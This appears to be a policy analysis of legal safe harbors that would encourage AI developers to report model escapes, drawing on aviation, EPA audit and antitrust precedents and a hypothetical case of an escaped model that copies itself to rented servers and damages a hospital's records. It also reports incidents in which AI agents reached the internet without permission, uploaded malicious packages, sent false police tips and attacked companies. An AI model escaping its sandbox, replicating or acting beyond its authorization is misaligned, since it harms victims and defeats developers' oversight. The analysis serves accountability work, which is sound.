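An American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. Victims' families sought reports that pilots had filed through the airline's employee program. In 1997, a federal court in Florida recognized a qualified privilege for the reports, which a strong enough need for the evidence can override. The court feared that pilots would stop reporting if plaintiffs could read the reports, and it found that the families had not shown sufficient need.

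In August 2006, a Comair plane tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Comair sought similar protection for its incident reports, but a federal court in Kentucky refused in 2008 and ordered the airline to hand them over. Congress had limited the FAA's power to release such reports but had not barred their use in private lawsuits, and the court declined to create a privilege itself.

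Both were trial-court rulings, so neither binds courts elsewhere. When an employee files a report, the airline can't know whether a plaintiff will eventually read it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's figures show that employees have kept using these programs anyway, so a guaranteed privilege doesn't seem necessary, though some employees may still have chosen not to file reports.

The uncertainty would probably matter more to an AI developer. Most aviation reports concern events that injured nobody, so the chance of a lawsuit is small. If an escaped model damaged a hospital's records, the hospital would have a large loss to sue over. A privilege like the one in the Cali case could prevent the hospital from obtaining the parts of the report that identified the model and described the developer's mistakes.

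### Who investigates when harm occurs

NASA's system can leave out accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) deals with them. The NTSB can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records, but it doesn't regulate anyone. It publishes its view of the cause, and after the TWA crash it issued 24 findings and criticized the FAA as well as the crew. Courts still decide who must pay damages. Federal law bars victims from using the board's report in those lawsuits, but they can use factual material that its investigators collect.

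Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for different designs. Aviation divides the two goals between agencies.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious incidents or investigates them independently. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the European Union does not require an outside investigation. OpenAI invited outsiders in but decided what they could examine.

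Copying NASA's system alone would therefore leave developers unprotected when an escape does the most damage. If the developer in the running case reports now, the harm still reaches $50 million, which in aviation would probably count as an accident. The developer would get no waiver, and NASA would pass its name on. This exclusion works in aviation because an airline can't hide a crash that leaves wreckage and missing passengers. An escaped model may leave neither, so a developer without protection might say nothing, and investigators wouldn't know about the escape.

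The aviation model fits near misses better. If a sandbox blocks an attempted escape, there is no victim to compensate, and other developers can still learn from the attempt. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) thinks voluntary channels generally suit such events better than formal incident reporting, and the federal guidance on AI agents takes a similar approach. Developers would benefit from keeping near-miss reporting voluntary, but aviation's experience supports doing so.

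### Anonymity among a handful of developers

Anonymity would probably protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot, whose report is one of about 11,000 filed that month, because the developer's report might be one of only three. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities. If those four exchanged anonymous reports, a company reading another's report could rule itself out and would have a one-in-three chance of guessing the author at random.

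The details would usually improve those odds. For example, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. If a report mentioned the package, anyone who checked the registry's records could identify the event, but omitting it would make the report much less useful to other registries. Reports could instead describe only the general weakness, such as a test environment whose software-download service had access to the internet. That would help other developers fix their sandboxes, but it wouldn't help a cloud provider find the copies still running.

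Removing names also protects an employee less when few people know about an incident. If only five engineers had read the logs, the developer would have few people to suspect. The waiver for reporting to NASA covers only penalties from the FAA, so a similar waiver would not protect an engineer from being fired.

### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most developed attempt to copy aviation's system for AI. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it on August 4 as a way to learn from failures without focusing on blame or enforcement, and cited NASA's system as an example. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a request for comments, so it is still a proposal.

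Members would report when an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected something was wrong. They would also report some near misses. Under the draft, according to Axios, a mistaken belief that an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. That would cover the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real companies during tests. The running case is less clearly covered, because putting copies on servers that the model had rented and paid for might not count as unauthorized access until the copies attacked someone.

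After the confidential first report, members would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate and give an update on repairs within 90. They would also notify customers within 72 hours, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. These rules would do much more for victims than NASA's system, which is not designed for notifying anyone that a particular person has harmed them.

SAFE also combines accident investigation with the collection of people's own accounts of what went wrong, which aviation keeps separate. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as analyzing flight accidents, but NASA sends those to other agencies and collects the personal accounts. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder, which accident investigators depend on. TinyFish (2026) counts nine categories of evidence that SAFE members would have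 to preserve, including prompts, the agent's actions and its credentials. These records could help a plaintiff, as could the logs called for in the federal guidance.

The draft offers members little legal protection in return. TinyFish quotes a passage from it under which regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and thinks companies will therefore be reluctant to report. This may be too pessimistic, because some members' customers could expect them to take part. But the proposal does not reduce the $70 million that reporting would cost the developer in the running case.

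Accascina mainly objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run SAFE with other organizations, and governments could take part only as observers. The Linux Foundation partly answers this by promising that no vendor or industry segment will control the findings. Accascina also wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, as NASA does, because developers outside the alliance will otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

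The alliance hopes companies will report because the security industry is already used to sharing information about threats. That habit developed mainly around attacks by outsiders, in which the reporting company is a victim, whereas a company reporting under SAFE would often be admitting that its own model was the attacker. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to the idea, but he said this about a week after the draft appeared, before any member had to file a report about itself.

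## Environmental audit privilege and reduced penalties

SAFE is still a draft, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines since 1995 to companies that report their own violations of federal pollution law, under its Audit Policy. By 2020, more than 10,000 organizations had reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities (EPA 2021).

Many states went further than the EPA. Some of their laws create a privilege that keeps a company's internal compliance review, known as an environmental audit, out of evidence, and some grant immunity from penalties. The privilege can protect the written audit even if the company tells nobody what it found, unlike a lower fine, which rewards the company for telling the regulator.

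### The EPA's nine conditions

The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, which the agency calls the economic benefit. The other punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory saves $200,000 by putting off a new filter and the EPA would add $300,000 as punishment. If the factory meets all the conditions in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), it pays only the $200,000. The EPA may waive that part too if the amount is insignificant. The conditions are:

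1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic compliance program.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering that a violation had occurred or might have occurred.
4. It found and reported the violation before a government agency began investigating or was about to find it, an outsider complained, or an employee blew the whistle.
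5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or notified the EPA that it needed longer, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or consent agreement.
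9. The company cooperates and gives the EPA the information it needs.

A company that fails only the first condition still gets a 75 percent cut in the punitive part, so the factory would pay $275,000. The EPA also generally will not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets the other eight conditions, unless its managers concealed, condoned or deliberately ignored violations. Individuals can still face prosecution, and the Justice Department makes the final decision on charges.

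The original policy allowed 10 days to report. The current policy allows 21 days, starting when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. If a similar rule had applied to AI, OpenAI's reporting period might have started in late May 2026, when one of its teams first saw an agent reaching the internet without permission.

The second condition would fit AI less well. A company can qualify even if the law required it to report the violation, but generally not if the law required the monitoring that revealed it. If lawmakers required developers to review every test log, an escape found that way would earn no reduction under the EPA's rule.

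The fourth condition puts some pressure on a company to report quickly even when no competitor could report first. In the running case, the developer would lose its penalty reduction if the engineer went to a regulator before it did.

### Privilege and immunity in the states

In the early 1990s, companies complained that regulators punished them for disclosing their own violations. The brewer Coors, for example, faced a fine after telling Colorado officials about emissions that the state might never have found. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993.

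*Privilege by Design* (Hester 2022) counts 27 states that have passed audit privilege or immunity statutes. Four later repealed them or let them expire, and Arizona's never took effect. Most of these states adopted both privilege and immunity, but Oregon's law protects only documents and Rhode Island's grants only immunity. The immunity usually doesn't cover crimes or prevent a court from ordering a company to fix the problem.

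A privilege can also affect victims, because some state laws bar private plaintiffs as well as the state from using an audit in a civil case. In the running case, the hospital could then lose access to the engineer's account of why the sandbox failed. The EPA's policy does not stop private lawsuits, and a company's disclosure could even help someone bring one.

The EPA opposed privilege laws from the start. Among the reasons in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) were that:

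- secrecy would undermine public trust in companies that policed themselves
- companies would label almost any damaging evidence an audit, including health studies and data on contaminated sediment
- courts would have to hold expensive closed hearings to decide what the privilege covered
- lower penalties already gave companies enough reason to audit.

The EPA also objected to immunity because it prevented states from imposing penalties that matched the seriousness of a violation. The agency had leverage, since states run many federal pollution programs on its behalf. In a 1997 memo, Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues at the EPA reminded its regional offices that a state must keep adequate enforcement powers to run these programs.

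Supporters of privilege replied that the EPA's promises were unreliable. The agency says it won't request an audit report to start an investigation, but it may ask for one if it has other evidence of a violation. Its policy is only guidance, which it can change without notice and companies can't enforce in court. Hester quotes the Supreme Court's remark, made about a different privilege, that an uncertain one "is little better than no privilege at all". He has worked on disputes over audit privilege, including some with the EPA.

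Both sides of the debate over audit privilege cited a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. The EPA pointed out that the few large and mid-sized companies that did not audit ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons for not doing so. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in return for lower penalties. But 9 percent said they had been forced to disclose audit findings, and 12 percent said regulators had used voluntarily disclosed findings against them.

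The survey suggests that most companies would audit without a privilege. It is weaker evidence about whether they would write candid reports, because a company that avoided writing down its findings, as many did after data breaches, could still truthfully say that it audited.

Supporters also argue that the laws have worked. Patty Shwayder, a Colorado environmental official quoted in Hartman's *Environmental Audits*, said her state's law was benefiting the environment. According to Hester, such laws did not reduce states' ability to enforce environmental rules over nearly two decades. He concedes that the same argument supports the EPA, because auditing also grew under a federal policy that offered no privilege. He concludes that nobody has comprehensive data on whether privileges improve behavior or hamper enforcement.

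The dispute ended in a stalemate. As of 2000, federal courts had rejected the privilege every time a company claimed it in a government investigation. A company in a state that grants the privilege may therefore have to choose between reporting to the EPA for a lower fine and keeping its audit secret under state law, because disclosure to either the state or the federal government can weaken its protection from the other.

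### Mostly paperwork

The number of disclosures is a poor measure of the policy's value if the violations were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 cases that companies disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999, involving about 3,400 violations. They compared these cases with more than 18,000 from the EPA's ordinary enforcement over the same years.

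| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The first column shows the fines the EPA proposed before applying the discount, so the discount doesn't explain the gap. About half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, but counting those as zero wouldn't change the conclusion.

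In one large case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Most were failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Notifying authorities has some value, because firefighters need to know what is inside a burning building, but GTE was not admitting to any pollution.

Pfaff and Sanchirico think the way the EPA calculates discounts may explain why companies report this kind of violation. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company saves money by reporting only if the share of the fine it avoids is larger than its chance of escaping detection. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million. The EPA waived the punitive part, about 98 percent of the total, which makes reporting worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is more than about 2 percent. A factory that saved a lot of money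 by skipping pollution controls might have only half its fine waived, so it would save money by reporting only if its chance of getting caught were more than 50 percent.

By the same calculation, a similar policy for AI would probably encourage developers to report incidents such as a missed filing deadline or an escape that the sandbox blocked. The developer might face a fine and little else, so a waiver would remove most of the cost of reporting. Like antitrust leniency, a waiver would not be enough in the running case, because the developer would still owe its victims $50 million.

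Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data can't rule out. Companies may report small violations to appear cooperative and draw attention away from larger ones, or paperwork errors may be cheaper to find. Private lawsuits could also contribute, because many environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, but a company usually can't be sued for a reporting violation it has corrected and disclosed.

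More than half of the violations that companies disclosed between 1995 and 2020 involved reporting duties under a single law on emergency planning and chemical hazards.

### Inspections and the decision to report

A company's decision to report also depends on whether it expects an inspection. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they were inspected frequently. Facilities that disclosed were then less likely to be inspected, so some may have reported minor violations to keep inspectors away.

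Short and Toffel reached a similar result in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. The second finding is some of the best evidence that immunity encourages disclosure, though states that granted immunity may have differed from others in ways that also affected reporting.

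By contrast, Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. Large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy.

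The comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. Regulators had already caught every company in Stretesky's second group, so those companies had probably faced more inspections than a typical company that disclosed nothing. That would make it harder to see whether inspections encourage reporting. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a few more inspections would produce many more reports.

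One company's disclosure can also lead others in its industry to disclose. After the GTE case, ten other telephone companies reached agreements with the EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 sites. Similarly, Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But telephone companies knew that the EPA could inspect their sites for the same batteries, whereas AI developers in 2026 had no comparable inspector.

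### Whether disclosers improved

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests that they weren't using the policy only to avoid punishment. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, which seems a reasonable use of inspectors' time given the improvement.

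A 2008 version of the study found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short separated the facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of improvement only among those with clean records, and not among those with worse records, where improvement would have been most useful.

Short's later research on hundreds of industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act also found that promises to self-police improved compliance only under certain conditions. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that regulators got better results from monitoring companies than from warning them.

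None of these studies randomly assigned companies to disclose. A new manager who wants to clean up a plant may order an audit, report what it finds and replace old equipment in the same year. The plant would then improve after disclosing, even if disclosure had no effect. Researchers can compare it with a plant that has a similar record, but they can't observe what either manager intended.

No one knows how many violations companies found but didn't report. The EPA doesn't ask for notice before an audit, so it can't tell how many audits ended without a report. Texas has slightly better information, because facilities there notify the state when they plan an audit. In 2019 it received 2,421 such notices and 839 disclosures of violations. The other audits may have found nothing, still been under way, or found violations that were fixed without being disclosed.

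For many environmental violations, it might be enough for a company to fix the problem without reporting it. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that regulators could count this as a success if the company found the problem through its own audit. Unreported fixes work less well for an AI escape, because the developer may need cloud providers to search for copies it can't find itself.

### The policy in 2026

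The Audit Policy remains in force, and the EPA still lists the same nine conditions on its website. Companies report ordinary civil violations through eDisclosure, an online system launched in 2015 after the agency received large numbers of minor reports. The system immediately confirms that a company qualifies for penalty relief on certain routine violations. For more serious ones, it only acknowledges the report, and the company learns whether it qualifies only if the EPA later considers enforcement action.

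A developer reporting a major escape would find that uncertainty hard to accept, because it would be giving the government evidence against itself without knowing whether it would receive the discount. Automatic decisions also have risks. The National Law Review reported that the EPA's inspector general found weak controls on how the agency screened disclosures for eligibility and for signs of crimes or imminent hazards.

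In December 2025, the EPA told its staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement and long negotiations (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). ArentFox Schiff's law firm note, *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, recommends that companies keep using the Audit Policy, but they have less to gain from it if they expect fewer inspections. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's reasoning, if the chance of detection fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, the EPA would have to waive 90 percent of a fine, up from 80 percent, to make reporting worthwhile.

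### Chemical spills and escaped copies

Of the three models, the EPA's policy most closely matches the developer's situation in the running case. In both, the company reports itself, may be the only one that knows about the problem, and can limit the harm by acting early. Federal pollution laws also generally impose civil penalties regardless of fault, so the thousands of companies that have reported themselves did so under a rule much like strict liability, though mostly for violations that had harmed nobody.

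The policy offers the least relief when harm is serious. The hospital's damaged records could disqualify the developer under the eighth condition, even though its report would prevent another $250 million in harm. Hester likewise argues that, in pollution cases, the exclusion discourages audits by the companies with the most reason to conduct them.

The EPA has rarely used the exclusion. According to its January 2021 guidance (EPA 2021), it had denied relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times among the nearly 28,000 facilities. One case involved the evacuation of a community and another the death of an employee. The agency may have interpreted serious harm narrowly, or companies that had caused such harm may have seen no point in applying.

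The repeat-violation rule could also disqualify AI developers quickly. The EPA counts violations as a single disclosure if a company finds them in one review and reports them together, so Anthropic's three July incidents might have counted as one. A similar incident a few months later could have made the company ineligible for reduced penalties. Such a rule gives developers a reason to fix the underlying problem, but a developer that had already used its one penalty reduction would have less reason to report the next escape.

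Recovering the economic benefit would be harder too. An accountant can estimate what a factory saved by not buying a filter. A developer that skipped work on its sandbox might save $5 million in wages and release its model three months before a competitor. The head start could be worth far more than the wages, but nobody could reliably estimate its value.

The biggest difference is in proving that the clean-up worked. A company that spills a chemical may know how much its tank held, and inspectors can test the nearby soil and water. If workers recover 90 percent of the chemical, they have probably prevented much of the remaining harm.

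The developer's logs might show that an escaped model started 20 copies, but not how many more those copies made, so the total is unknown. Even if there were only 20, and searchers had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, they would have about a 12 percent chance of finding them all. Any copy they missed could make new ones. A cloud provider can confirm that it has removed the copies it found, but it can't check another provider's servers or a private computer that stores the weights without running them.

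The EPA may still grant relief for a violation that a company can't undo, if the company prevents a recurrence and takes any other steps needed to remedy the violation. A factory that ships hazardous waste without the required paperwork, for example, may no longer control the waste. Under a similar rule, the developer could qualify for a reduced penalty by searching thoroughly, sharing what it knew with cloud providers and closing the gap in its sandbox. Its signed statement after 60 days would confirm that it had done those things, but some of the copies might still be running.

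## What a safe harbor for AI escapes would have to settle

The antitrust, aviation and environmental programs offer little relief to a lone company whose mistake has hurt people who can sue. A safe harbor for escapes would need its own rules on which events qualify, what the developer gains, what it must do in return and who pays for the protection.

### Proposals to protect and to punish

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early case for protecting developers that report. They expected fear of liability to discourage reports, and they warned that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. For voluntary reporting, they proposed removing the developer's name from damaging reports before other companies saw them. If the law required reports, they proposed adding penalties for false or careless reports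 and a liability safe harbor modeled on environmental and financial regulation. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection.

Their safe harbor would cover liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. That could protect a developer only from liability for what its report says, or also from damages for the escape itself. In the running case, the difference is $50 million.

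GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Most of its other recommendations would make incidents harder to conceal. Developers would have to report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and the rules would specify which data developers must preserve. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would raise the probability of detection.

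Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers that fail to disclose incidents instead. In one version, a developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident. In a milder version, it would owe them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so. The stricter version removes any reward for leaving logs unread, but it also punishes a careful developer that missed something. The milder one requires a court to judge how hard the developer looked. The extra damages could go to the victim or to the government. Paying the victim would give people with damaged systems more reason to trace the attack.

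The White House seems to have tried both approaches within weeks. When its task force demanded incident reports in October 2026, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, the White House advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That account comes from Emergent, a software company, and relies on an unnamed official. Even if it is accurate, the advice would not bind state attorneys general or stop the hospital from suing.

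Other proposals would protect developers based on what they do before anything goes wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would limit a developer's liability for catastrophic harm if it had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

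A shield of this kind does little to encourage self-reporting, because it also protects developers that stay silent. If the developer in the running case owed no damages, reporting would still cost it $20 million in fines and lost reputation, while silence would cost almost nothing. A safe harbor encourages reporting only if developers that stay silent lose its protection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) opposes a blanket safe harbor because it regards liability for severe harm as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

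### Which events qualify

California asks developers to report most escapes only after somebody has been hurt. Its governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed one, which appears alongside its piece *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Under the proposed definition, a developer would have to report whenever a model got around its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, or someone took or altered unreleased weights, even if no harm followed.

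An engineer can observe these events. The current law also covers deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer may honestly be unable to judge whether it does. Under the proposed definition, the escape in the running case would qualify as soon as the model left its sandbox, when a report could help most.

Whether to require reports of near misses is harder to settle. LawAI would require developers to report them, along with any other incident the developers consider material to public safety. Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) also favors mandatory reporting, because it considers voluntary disclosure biased toward underreporting. The Frontier Model Forum, however, argues that broad definitions of reportable incidents produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report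 different things. It also says companies will share fewer warnings with each other if sharing one triggers a duty to report it.

The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule. But the number of reports could be a problem. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a month and its sandbox blocked an attempted escape in 1 percent of them, it would have 1,000 near misses a month, most of them probably alike. A law could require monthly totals for routine blocked attempts, and separate reports only when a model got past at least one barrier.

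Near misses are also the easiest events to protect, because they usually leave nobody with a claim for damages. The aviation and environmental programs are much better precedents for protecting near misses than for protecting harmful escapes, since both exclude cases of serious harm.

### How soon the developer must report

Hoefer points out that there are several separate delays to track after an incident. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline that started at detection would have covered only the last few days of that period.

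A safe harbor could deal with the longer delay by protecting only developers that had looked for escapes. LawAI would pair its broader definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that developers could not benefit from willful blindness. A developer that followed its procedures but still missed an escape could then report it late without losing protection.

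A very short deadline after the developer learns of an escape gives cloud providers and victims more time to act but may produce a report full of guesses. An antitrust-style marker would help. The developer could secure its place within a day by reporting that copies of a model might be running on certain servers, and then have several weeks to explain why. It would lose the protection if it never sent the explanation.

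A safe harbor should still give some protection to developers that miss the reporting deadline, or a new chief executive will have little reason to reveal an old escape. But if late reports get too much protection, developers will wait to see whether anyone notices. A smaller waiver for late reports, available only if no outsider has begun to investigate, would reduce the incentive to wait.

### What a candid report gives a plaintiff

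Suppose the engineer writes that the model escaped through the package service, that colleagues had reported the gap in March, and that a manager postponed the repair to meet a release date. Other developers could use this account to check their own sandboxes, but the hospital could also use it to prove that the company's model did the damage, that the company knew about the danger, and that a repair was available.

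With the report, the hospital also would not need to find an expert to interpret millions of lines of logs. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs may struggle to find one, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, attributes companies' reluctance to share incidents to this legal exposure, since a record of harm is also the starting point of a tort claim. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the analyst Adam Thierer warns that reports could lead to litigation, but a representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argues that a company can cite its participation in reporting as evidence of due diligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that transparency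 reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers.

The due diligence argument is strongest for a careful developer that faces a negligence claim over an incident victims already know about. It is much weaker in the running case, where the report would reveal whom to sue. Under strict liability, proof of diligence might prevent punitive damages, but the developer would still have to pay for the harm.

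### Protecting the report but not the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping an investigator's analysis confidential while disclosing the technical evidence. The same rule could apply to a company's report of an escape. Engineers could then write frankly, and the company could not make an embarrassing fact secret by putting it in the report.

This arrangement would mainly hurt victims who had to prove negligence. In the earlier example, losing access to a careless developer's analysis would reduce the hospital's expected award by $15 million if everyone already knew whose model was responsible.

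Keeping the developer's identity secret would weaken the hospital's claim far more. If the hospital had only a 10 percent chance of identifying the developer on its own, and the law also waived the other costs, reporting would cost the developer an average of $5 million. The developer would gladly report, but the hospital would usually recover nothing. A secrecy rule that covers the source of an attack therefore effectively waives compensation.

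Lawmakers would also have to decide whether victims could use a protected report to look for other evidence. If a rule only keeps the report from the jury, lawyers for a hospital harmed by an escape could still read that the developer's employees had reported a gap in March, and ask for the emails about it. That would leave developers almost as exposed as doctors are under many apology laws. A more protective rule would give the full account only to the regulator and send victims a factual notice. It would also have to protect the developer's copy, because a court could otherwise order the company to hand it over.

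### What the law could waive

**Fines** are the easiest penalty to waive. The money would go to the government, so no victim loses compensation, and an agency can often promise the waiver itself. LawAI suggests a partial version, in which the EU's AI Office could treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and monitor them rather than punish them. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. But such promises depend on the office keeping them, and OpenAI did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems to the AI Office.

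The case for waiving **punitive damages** is stronger than it first appears. A candid report is the document most likely to show that managers knew about a danger, so a developer may face punitive damages because it reported honestly. If the engineer's account gave the hospital a 20 percent chance of winning an extra $100 million in punitive damages, it would add $20 million to the expected cost of reporting. A waiver would remove that amount and leave ordinary compensation untouched. The objection is that punitive damages deter the worst conduct, and Weil would also use them to make developers pay for catastrophes they narrowly avoid. A law could partly meet this objection by still allowing punitive damages against developers that took a risk deliberately or recklessly.

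**Compensation** is the largest item and the hardest to justify waiving, because the hospital did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan's work on insolvency offers one argument for some relief. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take even bigger risks before the case ends in the hope of earning enough to survive. Limiting what a developer owes if it reports early would make those risks less attractive. A fund could pay the hospital the rest.

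### The running case with a safe harbor

The table shows how different rules would change the developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars. The detection probability is 0.1 except in the last two rows.

| Rule | Report | Stay silent and do nothing | Stay silent and clean up | Who bears the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 30 | 15 | Victims, who mostly go unpaid |
| Waive the $20 million in other costs | 50 | 30 | 15 | The public, which gives up fines |
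| Waiver, and a fund pays half the compensation | 25 | 30 | 15 | The public and whoever finances the fund |
| Waiver, half-fund and a $100 million surcharge | 25 | 40 | 25 | The same, plus developers caught hiding escapes |
| $550 million surcharge alone | 70 | 85 | 70 | Developers caught hiding escapes |
| Detection probability of 0.25 alone | 70 | 75 | 30 | Whoever pays for monitoring |
| Detection probability of 0.65 alone | 70 | 195 | 70 | Whoever pays for monitoring |

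The waiver alone fails to give developers enough reason to report, as antitrust leniency did. If a fund also pays half of the $50 million in compensation, reporting costs the developer $25 million, which is less than doing nothing would cost. The fund would have to pay at least 40 percent for reporting to cost no more than doing nothing.

But $25 million is still more than a quiet clean-up costs. Without a surcharge, the fund would have to pay more than 70 percent of the compensation to make reporting cheaper. A smaller fund could work if lawmakers also penalized silence. If the fund pays half, a surcharge of $100 million makes reporting as cheap as a quiet clean-up, and doubling the detection probability to 0.2 has the same effect.

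A surcharge needs no fund, and honest developers never pay it. But it works here only if a court could collect at least $700 million from the developer. With the half-fund and the smaller surcharge, $250 million would be enough, so the combination would deter many companies that a surcharge alone could not.

Better detection also helps the victims of developers that never report, but somebody has to pay for it. Cloud providers might have to keep more records and inspect more of their customers' programs, which would reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with AI escapes. If the developer can clean up quietly, relying on detection alone would require a detection rate of 65 percent, which would be very hard to achieve for copies that look like ordinary software.

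The developer still has no financial incentive to read its logs. Its expected cost is $2.25 million if it reviews them and reports any escape under the half-fund, but $1.5 million if it leaves them unread. The review would pay for itself only if reporting an escape cost no more than $10 million. A safe harbor therefore needs a separate duty to look for escapes, such as the one LawAI proposes, or extra damages for failing to look, as Ramakrishnan suggests.

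### Who finances the fund

Taxpayers could finance the fund, on the theory that everyone benefits if a developer stops an escape early, but they would then pay for the mistakes of some very rich companies. A levy on developers seems fairer, though careful developers would subsidize careless ones unless the levy reflected each company's record.

The timing of the levy also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If they split each payment equally after a report, the reporting company would owe $5 million of the fund's $25 million, raising its total cost from $25 million to $30 million, the same as the cost of doing nothing. If all five paid into the fund every year regardless of who reported, the levy would not affect the decision to report.

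### What the developer must do in return

A regulator should not waive anything for a developer that reports an escape but leaves others to deal with it. In the running case, reasonable conditions would require the developer to preserve the logs, help cloud providers find the copies, warn the hospital and give investigators access.

Logging rules should apply before any escape, because developers can't preserve records they never kept. LawAI would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. That might be too short. Copies of a model can sit unused for a long time, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. Longer storage costs more and leaves more evidence for plaintiffs, which is a reason to make it a condition of the safe harbor.

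The safe harbor can only require a developer to try to contain an escaped AI, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. The government also needs people who can act on the developer's report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a reporting mandate does not create the capacity to respond. If a developer reports on a Saturday night that there are copies on rented servers, an official must be able to reach the server providers before Monday.

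Of the conditions a safe harbor could set, developers have most reason to resist warning victims, because a warning tells people whom to sue. This condition is also the hardest to drop, because a hospital that hears about the escaped copies can disconnect its records system that day, while a confidential report to a regulator protects the hospital only if an official passes the warning on.

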